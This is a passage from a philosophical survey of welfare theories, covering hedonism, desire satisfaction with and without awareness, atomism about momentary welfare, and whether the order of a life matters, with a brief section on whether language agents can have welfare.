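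But a difference in content need not be a difference in welfare. The woman on Earth and her twin each have what they wanted, water in one case and XYZ in the other. Both are right about what they have and enjoy it equally, and it is hard to believe that either is better off. Truth-adjusted hedonism also implies that they are equally well off. Bea's case differs because nobody in her world fits what she is pleased about. So Twin Earth by itself seems to change only how we describe people's pleasures, and we need a further premise, such as that truth has value, to derive a difference in welfare.

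The simple hedonist will add that pleasure is not good because of its content. Rachels (*Hedonic Value*, 1998) argues that pleasant experiences are intrinsically pleasant, and that their pleasantness does not consist in anything outside them. If a pleasure's value depends only on how pleasant it is and how long it lasts, a person's surroundings can change what the pleasure is about without changing its value.

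### How long a feeling takes

Simple hedonism measures pleasure by intensity and duration. If *i*(*t*) is the intensity of a person's pleasure at time *t*, the amount of pleasure in an hour is the area under the curve of *i*(*t*) for that hour. A single instant has no duration, so the amount of pleasure in it is zero. We can still say how well off she is at that instant, but this is the rate at which her pleasure accumulates.

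A car's speed at noon, unlike its position at noon, depends on where it is just before and after. Delight in a melody seems more like speed than position, since nobody can hear a melody in an instant. If so, the strict version of moment-internalism, on which welfare at a time depends only on that time's intrinsic properties, is false of instants.

The simple hedonist can respond by defining a "moment" as a short stretch of time, long enough for the feeling to occur. This seems a small concession, though it is unclear how long the stretch should be. Bramble quotes Eric Schwitzgebel, who asks whether emotional experience typically passes in a few moments or lasts a while, and doubts that we can reliably answer such questions by introspection.

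Moods raise a related problem. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), Daniel Haybron treats happiness as a person's emotional condition, which includes both her moods and her propensity to have certain moods. A woman who is anxious this month may feel nothing unpleasant while absorbed in a film, yet small setbacks would still upset her more than usual.

If anxiety is a disposition like fragility, it can be fully present during the film. A glass is fragile now because of its present structure, even if it never breaks. But if being anxious this month consists in a pattern of anxious episodes, whether she is anxious during the film depends partly on what she feels before and afterwards. Only the second account conflicts with moment-internalism. A simple hedonist can accept either account of moods, because he counts the unpleasant episodes and treats the disposition as their cause.

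Bramble must be careful not to leave out feelings that people fail to notice. He quotes Haybron's example of someone who stops noticing a refrigerator's whine, then realizes when the compressor cuts out that the noise had been making her miserable. Her experience was already unpleasant before the silence revealed it, so her welfare during that earlier hour can depend only on that hour, even if she couldn't assess it until later.

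### Pleasures we have had before

Bramble's hedonism makes the value of a pleasure depend on the rest of a person's life. He argues that a purely repeated pleasure, one that introduces nothing qualitatively new in how it is pleasurable, adds nothing in itself to lifetime well-being. In *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, he says more cautiously that it adds little or nothing. His examples include laughing repeatedly at the same sitcom and Roger Crisp's imaginary oyster, whose whole life is one mild sensual pleasure. Extra years of that pleasure don't seem to make the oyster's life better for it.

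Suppose Ann's coffee gives her exactly the same pleasure, worth 4 units, on each of 1,000 mornings. A simple hedonist counts 4,000 units. If the first cup contributes its full 4 units, Bramble counts only 4. His total is the same whichever cup came first, so he need not care about the order of events in a life. But he denies that lifetime welfare is a sum of moments valued independently, because what a cup contributes depends on whether Ann has had the same pleasure at another time. None of this makes Ann's welfare different from that of Bea, who has drunk the same coffee with the same pleasure.

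Bramble considers the objection that smelling a gardenia is glorious even for the hundredth time. He replies that many apparent repetitions contain something new, as when we drink the same coffee with new friends. He adds that even a pure repetition can refresh us or keep us going until the next new pleasure. These replies explain why we should keep smelling gardenias, but not why the hundredth smell seems good in itself while it lasts.

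The simple hedonist can explain the value of variety differently, by saying that repetition bores us. Someone who listens only to the Beatles will soon enjoy them less. Bramble accepts this but thinks variety has value beyond preventing boredom. The sitcom case supports him only if we can imagine someone laughing as heartily at the fiftieth viewing as at the first, and I suspect many of us imagine the laughter fading.

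Pain is a harder test for Bramble's view. If purely repeated pains also make no difference to welfare, then someone who has already had a certain agony a hundred times is not made worse off, in itself, by having it again, which is very hard to believe. If repeated pains do count, Bramble needs to explain why repetition cancels the value of pleasure but not the disvalue of pain. The simple hedonist avoids this problem by counting every pleasure and pain each time it occurs.

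## Desire satisfaction as a match between mind and world

A desire theorist starts from what a person wants and asks whether she has it, whereas a hedonist, even one who discounts pleasure in what is false, starts from what she enjoys. Economists did much to spread the desire theory. Heathwood (2014) recounts in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that A. C. Pigou still held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, which he proposed to measure in money, by way of people's desires. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

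### Adding up satisfied and frustrated desires

The simplest form of the theory counts frustrated desires as bad for us, just as satisfied ones are good, and gives stronger desires more weight. If a person has desires of strengths *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, her welfare is

*W* = *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*v*ₙ

where each *v* is +1 if that desire is satisfied and −1 if it is frustrated. Suppose each novelist wants real readers to love her book, with strength 6, and wants to feel appreciated, with strength 4.

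| Desire | Strength | Ann | Bea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real readers love her book | 6 | +6 | −6 |
| She feels appreciated | 4 | +4 | +4 |
| Total | | +10 | −2 |

Ann and Bea are duplicates and feel exactly the same, yet their scores differ by 12, and Bea's is below zero. The theory is therefore incompatible with subject-internalism.

The minus sign reflects what Heathwood calls the Frustration View, that a frustrated desire is the basic bad, just as a satisfied one is the basic good. Other desire theorists think the basic bad is getting something we are averse to, not merely missing something we want. If frustration counted as 0 and Bea had no aversion to lacking readers, she would score 4. She would still be worse off than Ann, but her life would be missing a good rather than containing a bad.

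The sum also depends on both women wanting to have readers for its own sake. Heathwood imagines someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there, but then has to cancel her trip. The snow falls but does her no good. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only desires for things wanted for their own sake. If Ann and Bea wanted readers only to feel appreciated, the first row would drop out and each would score 4. Heathwood doubts that this restriction is always right, because a father who longs to see A's on his son's report card seems to benefit when he sees them, even if he wants them only for what they lead to.

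### Why the world comes into it

Desire theorists can say that most of what we want is outside our minds. If we asked Bea what she wanted, she would say she wanted people to read her novel and be moved by it. She would be unlikely to mention the pleasure she feels when a letter arrives, and if she did, she would probably call it a response to having what she wanted. Someone who counts only that pleasure toward her welfare is counting a usual effect of getting what she wanted instead of the thing itself.

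The theory also respects the resonance constraint. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things that leave her "utterly unimpressed" and always will. The theory can explain why its rivals seem plausible. Almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which may be why these seem good for everyone. But Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that knowledge does not benefit someone with no interest in it as that it does.

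These two considerations support different parts of the theory. A theory on which Bea benefits merely from believing that she has readers would also satisfy the resonance constraint. Only the claim about what people want makes welfare relational, and it is a claim about most people. If someone wanted only a calm mind, her welfare would depend entirely on her inner states, even according to the formula.

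Critics object that people can want anything. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. According to the formula, an accurate count is as good for him as a cure would be for a medical researcher who wanted it equally. Heathwood's preferred reply is to accept this and add that we can still criticize a life on moral or aesthetic grounds. An objective-list theorist will still object that the counter's life is poor *for him*. But this objection is about which objects are worth having, so it doesn't support the view that only inner states matter.

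### Actual and idealised desires

Suppose Ann wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that she has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists would say that what is good for her is what she would want if she vividly appreciated all the relevant facts, rather than what she actually wants. If she appreciated those facts, she probably wouldn't want the pie. Murphy (1999) described a "remarkable consensus" among desire theorists in favour of idealising desires in some way like this.

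Heathwood thinks the pie case gives us no reason to idealise, because we can distinguish what is good in itself for Ann from what is good for her given its effects. Say she wants the pie with strength 5, not to feel sick tomorrow with strength 8, and to go hiking tomorrow with strength 6. If she eats the pie, her total is 5 − 8 − 6 = −9. If she leaves it, her total is −5 + 8 + 6 = 9. On this theory, she should leave the pie, even though eating it would be a small good in itself. That seems to fit the common experience of enjoying something and suffering for it later.

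Idealising desires also creates a problem, which James Griffin illustrates with caviar. Perhaps he would want caviar if he fully appreciated its taste. But he hasn't acquired the taste, so giving him some now would do him no favour. Peter Railton's version avoids this by asking what a person's informed self would want his actual self to have. Heathwood replies that the informed self might despise the ignorant one and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual self, but then the explanation of what is good for him would be circular.

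Idealising changes which desires count, but welfare remains just as relational because what the person would want must still be the case. Idealising could even widen the gap between the novelists' scores. If Bea knew who wrote her letters, she might no longer want to feel appreciated because of them. She would then lose her 4 and score −6.

### Being drawn to something and being moved to get it

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, relies on a distinction between two senses of "want". In one sense, I want whatever I am disposed to try to get, for whatever reason, while in the other I want only what genuinely attracts me. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, illustrates the difference with George H. W. Bush's remark about a budget concession to the Democrats: "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". Bush made the concession, so he wanted to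 in the first sense, but he was saying that he didn't want to in the second.

Heathwood holds that only desires involving genuine attraction bear on welfare. Suppose you crave the last slice of pizza but leave it for a friend because you think that is selfless. If your craving has strength 5 and your resolve has strength 6, counting both implies that you did better by giving up the slice (6 − 5 = 1) than you would have by eating it (5 − 6 = −1), which makes your sacrifice look like self-interest. If your resolve involves no attraction, only the craving counts, and giving up the slice left you worse off than eating it would have. For someone who delights in her friend's pleasure, the generous desire would count as well.

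The same distinction handles a case of Parfit's. He offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and promises a lifetime's supply. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, provided the dose arrives within the hour. If welfare is simply the sum of satisfied desires, the drug would make you much better off by satisfying thousands of strong ones, which few people believe. Parfit concluded that we should consider a person's preferences about her life as a whole. Heathwood can instead say that the addict is moved to take the drug without finding it appealing. "Strength" in the formula must then mean strength of attraction, since a person can have a powerful urge for something that doesn't attract her.

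Heathwood does not claim to define the two senses strictly, so some cases will be hard to classify. The novelists' case is not hard, because both women are genuinely attracted to having real readers, though Bea does not have them.

### Believing that one has what one wants

Some desires, like Sheila's hope for the squirrel, seem too remote from us for their satisfaction to benefit us. Kagan imagines wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. If it is prime, the formula implies that he gets a benefit he could never detect. Parfit's Success Theory excludes such desires, but Heathwood objects that this kind of restriction excludes too much, since a devoted fan surely benefits when her team wins.

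Heathwood has suggested that these desires are irrelevant because they are distant from the person's awareness. In *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2005), he defends subjective desire satisfactionism, the view that welfare consists in the *perceived* satisfaction of desire. Forrester, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, takes this to mean that a person benefits if she wants something and believes she has it, whether or not she is right. On that reading, Ann and Bea both score 10.

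The view excludes the atoms and includes the fan who sees her team win. It also avoids a paradox. Suppose someone who hates herself has only one desire, to be badly off, with strength 5. Under the original formula, if she is badly off, her desire is satisfied and she scores +5, so she isn't badly off. If she isn't badly off, she scores −5, so she is badly off. When only her belief counts, there is no contradiction, because if she believes she is badly off, she scores +5 and is mistaken.

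But Heathwood accepts that, on his view, people benefit from thinking they have got what they want, whether or not they have. He also believes that pleasure reduces to desire, and he argues that the best desire theory is therefore equivalent to the best form of hedonism. A desire theorist who was drawn to the view because novelists want actual readers will think this concedes too much. Forrester points out that if it is easier to convince yourself that you have something than to get it, subjective desire satisfactionism makes self-deception the better way to increase your welfare. Few of us can believe things at will, so the theory would seldom favor self-deception in practice. Still, it implies that if a pill could persuade Ann that she had readers, taking it would be as good for her as writing a book that readers loved.

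### Knowing that one has what one wants

Forrester keeps the requirement that the desire be satisfied and adds that the person must be aware both that she has the desire and that what she desires is the case. Forrester uses "awareness" to mean conscious knowledge, so nobody can be aware of something false. Forrester also requires the desire, its object and the awareness to occur at the same time.

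One of Forrester's examples is an author under a repressive regime who wants nothing more than to be published. A confidant smuggles his manuscript abroad, where it is very well received, but the author never hears of it. Suppose he believes the book was never published. Versions of the theory disagree about whether an author benefits from having readers, or from seeming to have them.

| | Ann: has readers and knows it | Bea: has none but thinks she does | Smuggled author: has readers but thinks he has none |
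| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Satisfaction is enough** | Benefits | Doesn't benefit | Benefits |
| **Belief is enough** | Benefits | Benefits | Doesn't benefit |
| **Awareness is required** | Benefits | Doesn't benefit | Doesn't benefit |

Forrester supports the requirement by describing a man who has excellent but misleading evidence that all his desires are frustrated, when in fact all are satisfied. He is miserable every day, yet the standard theory implies that he could not be better off. Forrester adds that anyone who rejects the requirement should be willing to take a dollar to forget that their desires are satisfied.

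A standard desire theorist can reply that people usually want to *know* that they have what they want. If so, the miserable man has many frustrated desires, and forgetting would be far worse for us than losing a dollar. We can put Forrester's response in terms of the formula. Suppose the smuggled author wants readers with strength 6 and wants to know that he has them, also with strength 6. He has readers but doesn't know it, so his score is 6 − 6 = 0. If the manuscript had burned at the border without his hearing of it, both desires would have been frustrated and his score would have been −6 − 6 = −12. The fire would therefore have lowered his score by 12 without his ever hearing of it, and this difference is the same however much he wants to know.

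Forrester finds a difference like this incredible when the desire is about the number of atoms. The difference is much easier to believe when a man has worked for years on a book, and a desire theorist who accepts the verdict about Ann and Bea already accepts that undetected facts can matter. Forrester also describes a dog that wants its owner home and doesn't realize she is hiding in the bathroom. The dog seems no better off until it finds her, and a desire to know she is home can't explain this, because the dog has no concept of knowledge. But perhaps the dog wants its owner's company, which it doesn't yet have.

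True belief is not enough for Forrester, because a person could come by it through luck. Suppose that, unknown to Bea and the forger, a few hundred strangers bought her novel and loved it. She wants readers, has them, and believes she has them, but her only evidence is the forged letters. According to Forrester, these readers add nothing to her welfare. This is a serious drawback of the requirement, since someone might reasonably think that Bea is lucky to have readers even though her evidence for them is bad.

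This view demands more of the mind than the standard theory does, but it still makes welfare relational, because Bea cannot be aware of readers who don't exist. Forrester follows G. E. Moore in holding that a thing's value cannot depend on its relations to other things, so he assigns the value to a whole made up of the desire, its object and the awareness. None of these parts benefits anyone on its own. Like the state of Ann's being admired, this whole includes her readers and so extends beyond her.

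### Desires without experience

Forrester's requirement implies that a being without consciousness has no welfare, even if it has desires. The standard theory doesn't imply this, since on most accounts a desire need not be felt. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this point to language agents, which combine a large language model with stored records of observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, one agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and worked their suggestions into its plans. If desires are dispositions to bring things about, this agent seems to have a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also hold that anything that can possess a welfare good is a welfare subject. They conclude that such agents have welfare whether or not they are conscious, though they don't claim to have proved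 it.

If only genuine attraction counts, a disposition to throw parties may not be enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to something when its disposition arises normally, by reasoning towards its basic goals. Mogensen thinks attraction involves a disposition to positive affect, such as joy or contentment. He argues that affect may be unconscious, citing experiments in which faces flashed too briefly to notice changed how much thirsty people poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. So he allows that a being without consciousness might have a welfare, but he expects fewer to qualify on his account, because many theories of emotion require an agent to monitor its bodily states, which a system without a body cannot do. He worries, though, that these theories may generalize too readily from animals. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*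 reports that existing accounts of genuine desire fit our judgments about cases poorly, and defends two others that suggest artificial systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all.

Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026), grants that a satisfied desire can benefit someone who doesn't feel it, but holds that only a being capable of feeling good or bad can benefit from anything. Health may be a welfare good, he says, yet a healthy plant has no welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had imagined a being that behaves like a human but has no experiences, then added a constant mild pleasure unrelated to anything it does. They couldn't see why adding this pleasure would make its satisfied desires benefit it. Veit answers that this is the wrong kind of pleasure because it is unconnected to the being's desires. If the being felt satisfaction when it achieved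 its aims, he says, we would judge it better off. But a hedonist would agree, since the being would have more pleasure, so the example doesn't show that the satisfied desires themselves contribute anything. And if the feeling must be connected to the particular desire, Veit comes closer than he intended to requiring experience for each benefit.

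## The view that welfare at a moment is settled at that moment

Suppose we want to know how good a year Ann had. We could find how well off she was at each moment and add up the results. This method assumes atomism, the view that each moment has its own value, which we can work out without looking at the rest of the year. Atomism concerns only time, so an atomist can still hold that Ann's welfare depends partly on her relations to others, such as her readers.

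Raibley characterizes atomism by three theses, though he doubts that they amount to a strict definition:

1. Welfare at a moment is more fundamental than welfare over a year or a life, and explains it.
2. Welfare at a moment depends only on that moment (moment-internalism).
3. The order of the moments makes no difference to the value of the longer period.

Adding the values of different times is the simplest way to combine them without regard to order. If three successive days are worth 2, 5 and 8 to Ann, the total is 15 whatever order they come in. Averaging also ignores order, and here gives 5. But a fourth day worth 1 would raise the total to 16 and lower the average to 4, so an atomist still has to decide whether extra time of modest value makes a life better.

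Someone can accept one of these theses without the others. Velleman accepts moment-internalism but denies that lives are sums of moments. Antti Kauppinen, as Raibley reads him, thinks a moment's value derives from what it contributes to the whole life. On this view, a dull apprenticeship might be worth 3 rather than 1 because of the career that followed. Once we have looked at the whole life to determine that value, we can add it to the values of the other moments in any order.

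### Counting each good once

Atomism's best-known defenders, Feldman and Ben Bradley, are hedonists. Some earlier hedonists said that only pleasures are good in themselves for a person, but also that a life full of pleasure is good in itself for her, which seems contradictory. They also risked counting the same good more than once. Bradley (2021) illustrates this in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* with Connie and Tatjana, who are each happy to degree 10. Each woman's happiness is worth 10, and the combination is worth 20. If we counted all three as goods and added them up, we would get 40, twice the actual value.

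The same mistake is easy to make within one life. If Ann has a pleasure worth 10 in the morning and another worth 4 in the afternoon, her day is worth 14. Adding the value of the day to the values of its two halves would give 28.

As Raibley summarizes it, Feldman's remedy in *Basic Intrinsic Value* (2000) is to add up only the basics, the smallest states that are good or bad for a subject in themselves. A basic's value does not derive from the values of its parts. Raibley's example is Jones being happy to degree +12 at noon on March 25, 2000. It specifies a subject, a degree of happiness and a time, but no irrelevant details such as what Jones was wearing. The value of a period for Jones is the sum of the values of the basics about him in that period, and the value of his life is the sum for all the basics about him. Ann's day is still good for her, but its value derives from the two pleasures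 and adds nothing to theirs.

Other theories can have basics too. For an objective-list theorist, one basic might be a person's having a certain insight at a certain time. The theorist would then have to compare insights with pleasures on a single scale, which is difficult, but anyone who wants to add up different kinds of goods has that problem.

Feldman also requires a basic to have the same value in every context. If a basic is worth 12 to Jones, a world containing it must be 12 units better for him than an otherwise identical world without it. If Jones gets no benefit from enjoying someone's humiliation, then his being happy to degree 12 is not a basic, because its value depends on what he is happy about. The basic must therefore include the object of his happiness.

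Whenever context seems to change the value of a good, the framework lets us enlarge the basic until it includes that context. A truth-adjusted hedonist can count Ann's pleasure in readers who exist as one kind of basic, and Bea's pleasure in readers who don't exist as a less valuable kind. Feldman's method prevents double counting, but it doesn't determine how large the basics are.

### Bradley's argument from F and G

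Bradley's book *Well-Being and Death* (2009) contains an argument that the value of a basic must rest entirely on its intrinsic properties. Raibley quotes the central passage, which we can set out as follows:

1. A basic is an instance of a fundamental good-making or bad-making property, one that is completely responsible for how well a life goes.
2. Suppose that the only basic goods are instances of a property F, but that their value depends on whether there are also instances of another property, G.
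3. Then instances of F don't completely determine how much value there is.
4. So F isn't a fundamental good-making property after all. The fundamental property involves both F and G.

For example, suppose Ann delights in being admired. If her delight benefits her only because she really has admirers, then the delight and the admirers together make her life go well, rather than the delight alone.

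According to Raibley, Dale Dorsey and Jens Johansson found a gap in this argument. Even if a basic's value must rest on its intrinsic properties, the basic may be a complex situation whose parts are related to one another. Suppose that in March Ann wants her novel to be in print in June, and in June it is. A desire theorist can say that the basic is the whole situation of the March desire and its fulfilment in June. The relation between them is then internal to the basic, which meets Bradley's requirement. His argument shows that the basic must include G, but it doesn't show that F and G must occur at the same time, or that both must be inside Ann.

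Dorsey has a further objection, based on the resonance constraint, which says that something can be good for a person only if she endorses it. He thinks Bradley's principle would rule out every theory that respects this constraint. We might reply by including the endorsement in the basic good, so that what is good for someone who wants readers is the combination of wanting readers and having them. But Dorsey wants the person to endorse the very thing that is good for her, and she may have no attitude towards that combination. This version of the constraint seems too strict. If Ann cares about having readers and has them, it is hard to see why she would be alienated from this good merely because she had never thought about the combination.

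To reach moment-internalism, Bradley must also show that the principle about basics applies to times. He thinks that times are good or bad for people, and that their value must therefore rest on their intrinsic features. But as Raibley points out, few people think that times are basics, so a principle about basics may not apply to them. If every basic fits within a moment, and a moment's value comes only from the basics in it, moment-internalism follows. But if some basics stretch from March to June, they might contribute to Ann's life without contributing to any single moment of it.

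In his 2021 paper, Bradley allows for basics like these. He says that someone who thinks an improving life is better than a declining one can count long-lasting states among the basics. On his own view, which he calls Basics First, welfare at a time and lifetime welfare both come from the basics, and neither is more fundamental than the other. Strictly speaking, this conflicts with Raibley's first thesis, on which momentary welfare is more fundamental. So a philosopher can accept everything Bradley says about basics without being an atomist.

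### How much fits into a moment

Bramble (2018), in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, argues that if welfare at a moment depended only on that moment, there would be very little of it. He imagines Momentary Earth, a world that contains exactly what exists on our Earth right now but lasts only an instant. Nobody there has achieved anything, because nobody has had time to bring anything about, and nobody knows anything, because their beliefs have no causal connection to a past. Bramble says that if moment-internalism is true, a list theorist who counts achievement and knowledge as the main goods has to conclude that none of us is faring well or badly at any moment. He thinks desire theorists face a similar problem, because achievement and knowledge are the sorts of things people want.

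A list theorist can avoid this conclusion by weakening moment-internalism. Bramble supports the thesis mainly with cases in which a later event would have to improve an earlier time. For example, it seems wrong to say that success in adulthood made someone's childhood better. Even if he is right about these cases, they show only that the future does not affect present welfare. A list theorist can agree and still hold that the past affects it, so that Ann's novel counts as an achievement today because of the years she spent writing it.

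Bramble has another objection to hedonists who add up moments. Suppose that the shortest possible pleasure takes one second, and consider a life that lasts one minute. If the hedonist divides this life into sixty consecutive moments, a one-second pleasure that begins halfway through one moment and ends halfway through the next fits into neither, so it goes uncounted. If she allows moments to overlap, there are infinitely many of them, and she may count the same pleasure infinitely many times. She could assign half of the pleasure to each moment, but Bramble doubts that a fragment of a pleasure has to be good for anyone. He recommends a simpler solution to hedonists, which is to count the pleasure itself, once, wherever it falls. Basics First also permits this.

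Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to count more toward welfare at a moment while keeping all three of Raibley's theses. They divide momentary welfare into three parts. The discrete part covers what a person enjoys at the time, such as pleasure. The retrospective part depends on features of her past that bear on the present, and the expectational part depends on what she expects, or could expect, of the future. They apply this to someone who wins a Nobel Prize but is numb with surprise at the time and too modest to dwell on it later. The prize gives her little pleasure, but from then on it has retrospective value in light of the work that led to it.

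The retrospective part is hard to reconcile with moment-internalism. Imagine two prizewinners who are exactly alike today, except that one did the work and the other stole it. If the first is better off today, that is because of what happened years ago. Hersch and Weltman point out that we can calculate retrospective value now, without waiting for the rest of the person's life, but this shows only that it doesn't depend on the future. They also say it is a present fact about a person that her past contains certain features. But facts about other times can always be rephrased in this way, as when Parfit's cut cheek gave Confucius a new description. If such facts counted as part of the present, moment-internalism would rule out almost nothing.

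### Bramble's case against welfare at a time

Bramble himself goes further. He thinks there is no such thing as welfare at a moment, or over any period shorter than a life. His main argument starts from the premise that genuine welfare matters in itself and is an ultimate source of reasons, unlike the "welfare" of a car that has just been serviced. He adds that only lifetime welfare matters in this way, and concludes that only lifetime welfare is genuine.

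In one of his arguments for the second premise, a parent stands over a newborn's crib. The parent wants the child to have a happy childhood, but only as part of the best possible whole life. She doesn't count the happy childhood twice, once for what it contributes to the child's life and again for being good for the child during childhood.

Bramble then supposes that we did count twice, so that welfare at a time mattered in addition to lifetime welfare. To find how fortunate someone was overall, we would take her lifetime welfare and add her welfare in each second, of which an 80-year life contains 2,522,880,000. We would then add her welfare in every period of two seconds. For most people the total would be far greater than their lifetime welfare, which is absurd.

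Bradley replies that this repeats the mistake about Connie and Tatjana. Suppose a life contains a childhood pleasure worth 10 and two adult pleasures worth 4 and 6. The childhood is worth 10, the adulthood is worth 10, and the life is worth 20. All three assessments are correct, but they count the same pleasures. We find out how fortunate the person was overall by adding up the pleasures, which gives 20. The childhood matters, but its value is already included in that total.

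Bramble anticipates a reply of this kind. He says that even if lifetime welfare consists of welfare at times, it might have consisted of something else, and then welfare at times might not have mattered at all. He concludes that lifetime welfare is the ultimate source of our reasons. Bradley answers that a true theory of welfare is necessarily true, so lifetime welfare couldn't have consisted of something else. He adds that even if it could have, welfare at times would still matter in our world, though it might not in some other possible world.

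Rosati (2021), in *The Normative Significance of Temporal Well-Being*, also rejects the charge of double counting. Someone who assesses both a childhood and a whole life is assessing two different things, and need not add the results together. She thinks the same goods make both a life and parts of it go well. The years of a happy marriage help make a life good, and she finds it mysterious why such a marriage would give us reasons concerning the life but not those years.

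Rosati asks us to consider Frederick Douglass's years of enslavement in isolation. We judge that they were bad for him without waiting to find out how they affected his life as a whole. Bramble could reply, as he does about pain, that we judge so quickly because anything like this obviously lowers lifetime welfare. So Rosati stipulates that Douglass's lifetime welfare would have been the same without those years, because he would also have missed some of the later high points. She expects most of us to say that, for his sake, we would still not be indifferent between the two lives. This is a better test, but it is weaker than it looks because it is hard to believe that the totals would be equal. Rosati shares some of that doubt.

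Her last case is immortality. If we lived forever, she says, we wouldn't have lifetimes in the relevant sense, but some centuries would surely go better for us than others. On Bramble's view, our welfare would start to matter only if we drank an elixir that allowed us to die. Bramble could respond that an endless life is still a life, and that its value as a whole is what matters. But many endless lives would contain infinitely many pleasures, and he would need a way to compare them that didn't rely on the value of shorter periods.

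We often talk about how people are doing at particular times, so Bramble needs to explain what we mean. He suggests that "Ellen had a blessed childhood" might mean that the events of her childhood contributed a great deal to her lifetime welfare. Bradley points out that we can then define welfare at a time as the contribution that events at that time make to lifetime welfare. If Bramble accepts this definition, he agrees that there is welfare at a time and disagrees only about whether it explains lifetime welfare or is explained by it.

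Bradley also asks why pleasures would make a life better if they were worthless in themselves. Bramble could compare them to the notes of a melody, which may have no beauty on their own. The comparison is less convincing for pain. A toothache seems bad for the person who has it because of how it feels, whatever the rest of her life is like.

### One person becomes two

Bradley's other objection to treating lives as fundamental involves a person who divides. Suppose someone gets 10 units of pleasure and then splits into two people, each with all her states of mind. Each of them then gets 10 more units. How much welfare is there altogether?

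The answer may depend on what a person is. Four-dimensionalists think people extend through time much as roads extend through space. They typically say that there were two people all along, who shared their early stages as two roads may share a stretch before a fork. Each life contains 20 units, so the total is 40 if lives are fundamental. If we instead count the pleasures themselves, the total is 30, with 10 units before the split and 10 on each branch after it. Bradley finds 30 more plausible but admits that 40 might be right.

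The extra 10 comes from counting the pleasure before the split twice, once in each life. But other accounts of what happens to the person don't have this result:

| What happens in the split | Value of each life | Sum of lives | Sum of pleasures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people existed all along and shared their early stages | 20 and 20 | 40 | 30 |
| The original person ceases to exist and two new people begin | 10, 10 and 10 | 30 | 30 |
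| The original person survives as one of the two, and the other is new | 20 and 10 | 30 | 30 |

Bramble can therefore reach 30 by denying that people overlap. But he would then need to settle a dispute about personal identity before saying how much welfare there was, whereas Bradley can add up the pleasures without deciding which of them belong to the same person. Bradley adds that, according to four-dimensionalists, our practices typically pick out which stages make up a single person. If lives are fundamental, the amount of welfare in the world would depend partly on those practices, which many people would find hard to accept.

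Someone who thinks lives are fundamental might accept that the two lives overlap and subtract the value of the shared part, since 20 + 20 − 10 = 30. But this treats the early stage as having a value of its own that we should count only once. If its value lay only in what it contributed to lives, it would contribute 10 to each of the two lives, and there would be no reason to subtract anything.

Counting basics doesn't guarantee a total of 30 either. Each of Feldman's basics involves a particular subject. If two people shared the early stage, it seems that each was happy to degree 10 during it, so there are two basics and the total is 40. Bradley gets 30 by counting the early pleasure once, however many people had it. If he also accepts that there were two people all along, each of whom fared well to degree 20, he has to say that total welfare is 30 even though the two people's welfare adds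 up to 40. The case favors pleasures over lives as the fundamental unit only for someone who finds this mismatch easier to accept than counting one pleasure twice.

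## The view that the order and course of a life matter

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman denies that the welfare in a life is the sum of the welfare in its moments. He compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, continues through setbacks in early adulthood, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a disastrous middle age into a miserable old age. Each moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the improving life to be better for the person living it. He doesn't insist that they are right, but he thinks their judgment is at least reasonable, whereas it would be a miscalculation if a life's welfare were just a sum.

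Suppose two lives each consist of four twenty-year periods. The uphill life has welfare levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the downhill life has the same levels in reverse. To rank the uphill life higher, we need a rule that depends on when the good periods come, which means giving up atomism's neutrality about order.

| Rule | Uphill: 2, 4, 6, 8 | Downhill: 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up the periods | 20 | 20 |
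| Add half the change from first to last | 23 | 17 |
| Count the third period twice | 26 | 24 |
| Count the last period twice | 28 | 22 |

Welfare rises by 6 over the uphill life and falls by 6 over the downhill one, so the second rule adds 3 to the uphill total and subtracts 3 from the downhill total. The last three rules all rank the uphill life higher, but their rankings of other lives differ. Velleman rejects all these rules because he thinks no formula could calculate a life's value from its levels of momentary welfare, even if they are listed in order.

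### Two marriages

Velleman's best case for this compares two lives. In one, you have ten unhappy years with your first spouse, divorce, and immediately remarry happily. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness with your first spouse as the relationship matures. If your welfare is 2 during the bad years and 8 afterwards in both lives, each rule in the table gives them the same value, because the levels and their order are the same. Velleman thinks the life with one marriage may still be better if you see its bad years as the foundation of your later happiness and would see them as wasted in the other life.

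A desire theorist might explain this by saying that you wanted your first marriage to succeed, and it did in only one of the two lives. Velleman replies with a case in which, throughout the bad years, you wanted just as strongly to start afresh with someone else, though you never acted on it. Each ending then satisfies one of your early desires and frustrates the other, but he still prefers the one in which your efforts succeeded. The desire theorist can answer that someone who struggles for ten years to save a marriage usually wants the struggle not to be wasted. Velleman could stipulate that you had no such desire, but that makes his preference harder to share, because it is unclear why wasting your efforts would be bad for you if you never cared whether they were wasted.

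Velleman also points out that we value learning from our misfortunes. If the value of a life were the sum of the value of its moments, someone who suffered a tragedy could learn an equally valuable lesson from a book instead and be no worse off. The tragedy doesn't gain value merely by being a means to the lesson, because the value of a means doesn't add to the value of its end. If it did, we should pursue our goals by the longest possible route. He concludes that learning from the tragedy changes its meaning in the person's life, even though the tragedy was just as bad at the time.

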